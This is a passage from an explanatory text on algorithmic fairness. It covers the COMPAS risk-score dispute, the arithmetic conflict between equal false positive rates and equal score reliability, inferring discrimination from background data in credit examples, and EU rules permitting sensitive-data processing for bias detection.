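ProPublica emphasised the first two rows. Black defendants who were not arrested again were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have received a higher-risk score, and white defendants who were arrested again were more likely than black ones to have received a lower-risk score. Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied that a given score meant about the same for both races, as the last row shows. By that measure the tool is roughly fair, and if anything slightly lenient towards black defendants.

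Both sides' figures were correct, and a hypothetical tool shows why they could still disagree. The tool is applied to two groups of 1,000 people, one with 500 future offenders and the other with 400. In both groups, it flags 60% of the future offenders, and 60% of the people it flags go on to offend.

| | Higher-rate group | Lower-rate group |
|---|---|---|
| Future offenders flagged | 300 of 500 | 240 of 400 |
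| All people flagged | 500 | 400 |
| Flagged by mistake | 200 of 500 (40%) | 160 of 600 (27%) |

The tool is equally good at finding offenders in both groups, and its warnings are equally reliable, yet an innocent person in the higher-rate group is half as likely again to get one. In general,

false positive rate = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − v) ÷ v] × t

where p is the share of the group who reoffend, v is the share of flags that are right and t is the share of reoffenders whom the tool flags. If v and t are the same in two groups and p differs, the false positive rates must differ too. The only escape is a tool that flags nobody by mistake, or one that gets no flag right.

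A rule search can't determine whether a disparity amounts to discrimination, because the tester chooses the measure before the search starts. DivExplorer's search by false positive rate flagged African-American men, but a search of the same defendants by the reliability of high scores would find little wrong. The false positive rate matters most to a defendant jailed because of a score who would not have reoffended, while a judge who has only the score needs to know how reliable it is.

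Equalising the false positive rates usually requires a different cutoff for each race, and a court that used different cutoffs would treat defendants differently because of race. If the police arrest black people more often for the same conduct, a tool can predict arrests equally well for both races and still overstate how dangerous black defendants are.

### When nobody recorded the sensitive feature

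Many files contain no record of race, so rules based on them can't include it. Ruggieri and colleagues show that an analyst can sometimes work around this with outside data. Their example is redlining, the practice of refusing credit to whole neighbourhoods.

Suppose a bank gives a bad credit rating to 25% of applicants in New York but to 95% of those from one neighbourhood, where 80% of the people are black. Out of 100 applicants there, the bank rejects 95 and accepts 5. Even if all five of those accepted are black, it has rejected 75 of the 80 black applicants, or 93.75%. As a formula,

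share of the group refused ≥ 1 − (1 − r) ÷ s

where r is the refusal rate in the neighbourhood and s is the group's share of its applicants. Here that is 1 − 0.05 ÷ 0.80 ≈ 94%, at least 3.75 times the city's average rate.

The result is so precise only because the bank refuses almost everyone. With the same 80% share, lower refusal rates leave much more room:

| Refused in the neighbourhood | Lowest possible rate for black applicants | Highest possible rate |
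|---|---|---|
| 95% | 93.75% | 100% |
| 60% | 50% | 75% |
| 30% | 12.5% | 37.5% |

The calculation covers only black people in that neighbourhood. To say anything about the whole city, the analyst also needs to know what share of its black applicants live there. If it is 10%, the analyst can conclude only that the bank refuses at least 0.10 × 93.75% ≈ 9% of the city's black applicants, which is not evidence of discrimination when the average refusal rate is 25%. The share would have to be at least 27% for this minimum to exceed the average.

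It also doesn't show that the bank treats black and white neighbours differently. White residents of the same streets may fare just as badly. The disadvantage comes from how the bank treats the neighbourhood, so the bank could still try to justify its policy, for instance by citing falling house prices. But if it chose the neighbourhood because of who lives there, that would be direct discrimination.

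The formula requires the black share of applicants from the neighbourhood. Census data, the obvious source for the 80%, give the black share of residents instead. If only 10% of the applicants are black, the guaranteed minimum drops from 94% to 50%.

To test how well such inferences work, Ruggieri and colleagues hid the sensitive features in the German Credit data and tried to recover the disparities. One context covered people with a critical credit history, small savings, no checking account and at least 2.8 years' residence. In this context, 2.7% of people had bad credit, compared with 16.7% of those aged about 30 or under. An analyst who also knows that 95% of these young people are non-single women, and that at least 70% of the non-single women in the context are young, can infer that these women's rate of bad credit is at least 3.19 times the average for the context. The true figure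 was 3.37 times.

This is impressively close, but it relies on very good background data. If the analyst knows only that at least 90% of the young people are non-single women, the guaranteed ratio falls from 3.19 to 1.93. (The file's faulty codes for sex don't matter much here, since the experiment tests the arithmetic.)

When a feature has only two values, the analyst can use subtraction instead. In another context, 90% of all borrowers and 100% of the German nationals had good credit. If half the borrowers are foreign workers, all the borrowers with bad credit must be foreign workers, so 20% of them have bad credit, twice the average of 10%. If the analyst knows that share only to within half a percentage point, the ratio is guaranteed only to be at least 1.62.

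Across the whole file, with a minimum support of 0.3%, the method recovered 390 rules with a ratio of at least 4. But Ruggieri and colleagues had taken the background facts from the same file, which supplied 2.1 million of them even at a minimum support of 1%. They estimate that a real analyst would have thousands. Census tables, for example, don't usually report the sex of young people with small savings and no checking account. When Ruggieri and colleagues allowed only background facts with up to three conditions, the strongest result was two rules with a ratio of 2.45.

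Ruggieri and colleagues repeated the experiment on 827 bank loans from a 1999 data-mining contest. These records again show who had trouble repaying, not whom the bank refused, and this time they acknowledge it. They use the data to find rules that a bank might be tempted to adopt. Among borrowers with loans of about three years in regions with high crime and unemployment, 6% had trouble repaying. Among those in districts with at most two cities, 25% did. Everyone in this smaller group was over 56, and it contained 80% of the older borrowers in the larger group, so a bank that stopped lending in those districts would mostly be refusing older people.

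The paper puts the disadvantage for older borrowers at 4.2 times the average, which is the ratio for the districts (25% ÷ 6%). The paper's own formula also includes older people who live elsewhere, and gives about 3.3. Both figures are based on very few people. With a minimum support of 1%, or about nine borrowers, the method found no rule with a ratio of even 1.05.

### Permission to use sensitive data

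It would be simpler to record race and measure the disparity directly, but EU data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age aren't among them, so a tester can examine "women aged 60 or over" without special permission but would need it to examine "Roma women aged 60 or over".

The EU AI Act's exception for finding and correcting bias at first covered only providers of high-risk systems (the companies that develop them). *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the exception to a new Article 4a and extended it to organisations that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI. A bank that buys its credit-scoring model can now rely on the exception too. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*.

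The processing must be strictly necessary, and whoever does it must meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't do the job.
- Technical limits prevent reuse, and the data have strong security, including pseudonyms in place of names.
- Only authorised people have access, under strict and documented controls.
- No other party receives the data or gets access to them.
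- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed the sensitive data and why other data would not have worked.

The EU's data protection authorities had asked for such narrow limits in January, as National Law Review reports. For the organisations that the amendment added, the article is only a permission and states that they have no duty to look for bias. A bank that does not want to check for bias can therefore leave race out of its files.

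The first condition gives the redlining inference a practical use. If census data are enough to prove that a bank refuses at least 94% of black applicants in a neighbourhood, it will be hard to argue that the bank also needs each applicant's race. But if the data only place the refusal rate between 12.5% and 37.5%, the bank has a documented reason to collect applicants' race.

The ban on access by other parties could complicate independent audits. An outside auditor may have to write the search program, let the bank run it, and accept the resulting list of groups and rates without seeing the underlying records. The duty to delete the data also makes it harder to check later whether a repair has lasted or has created a disparity in a previously unexamined group.
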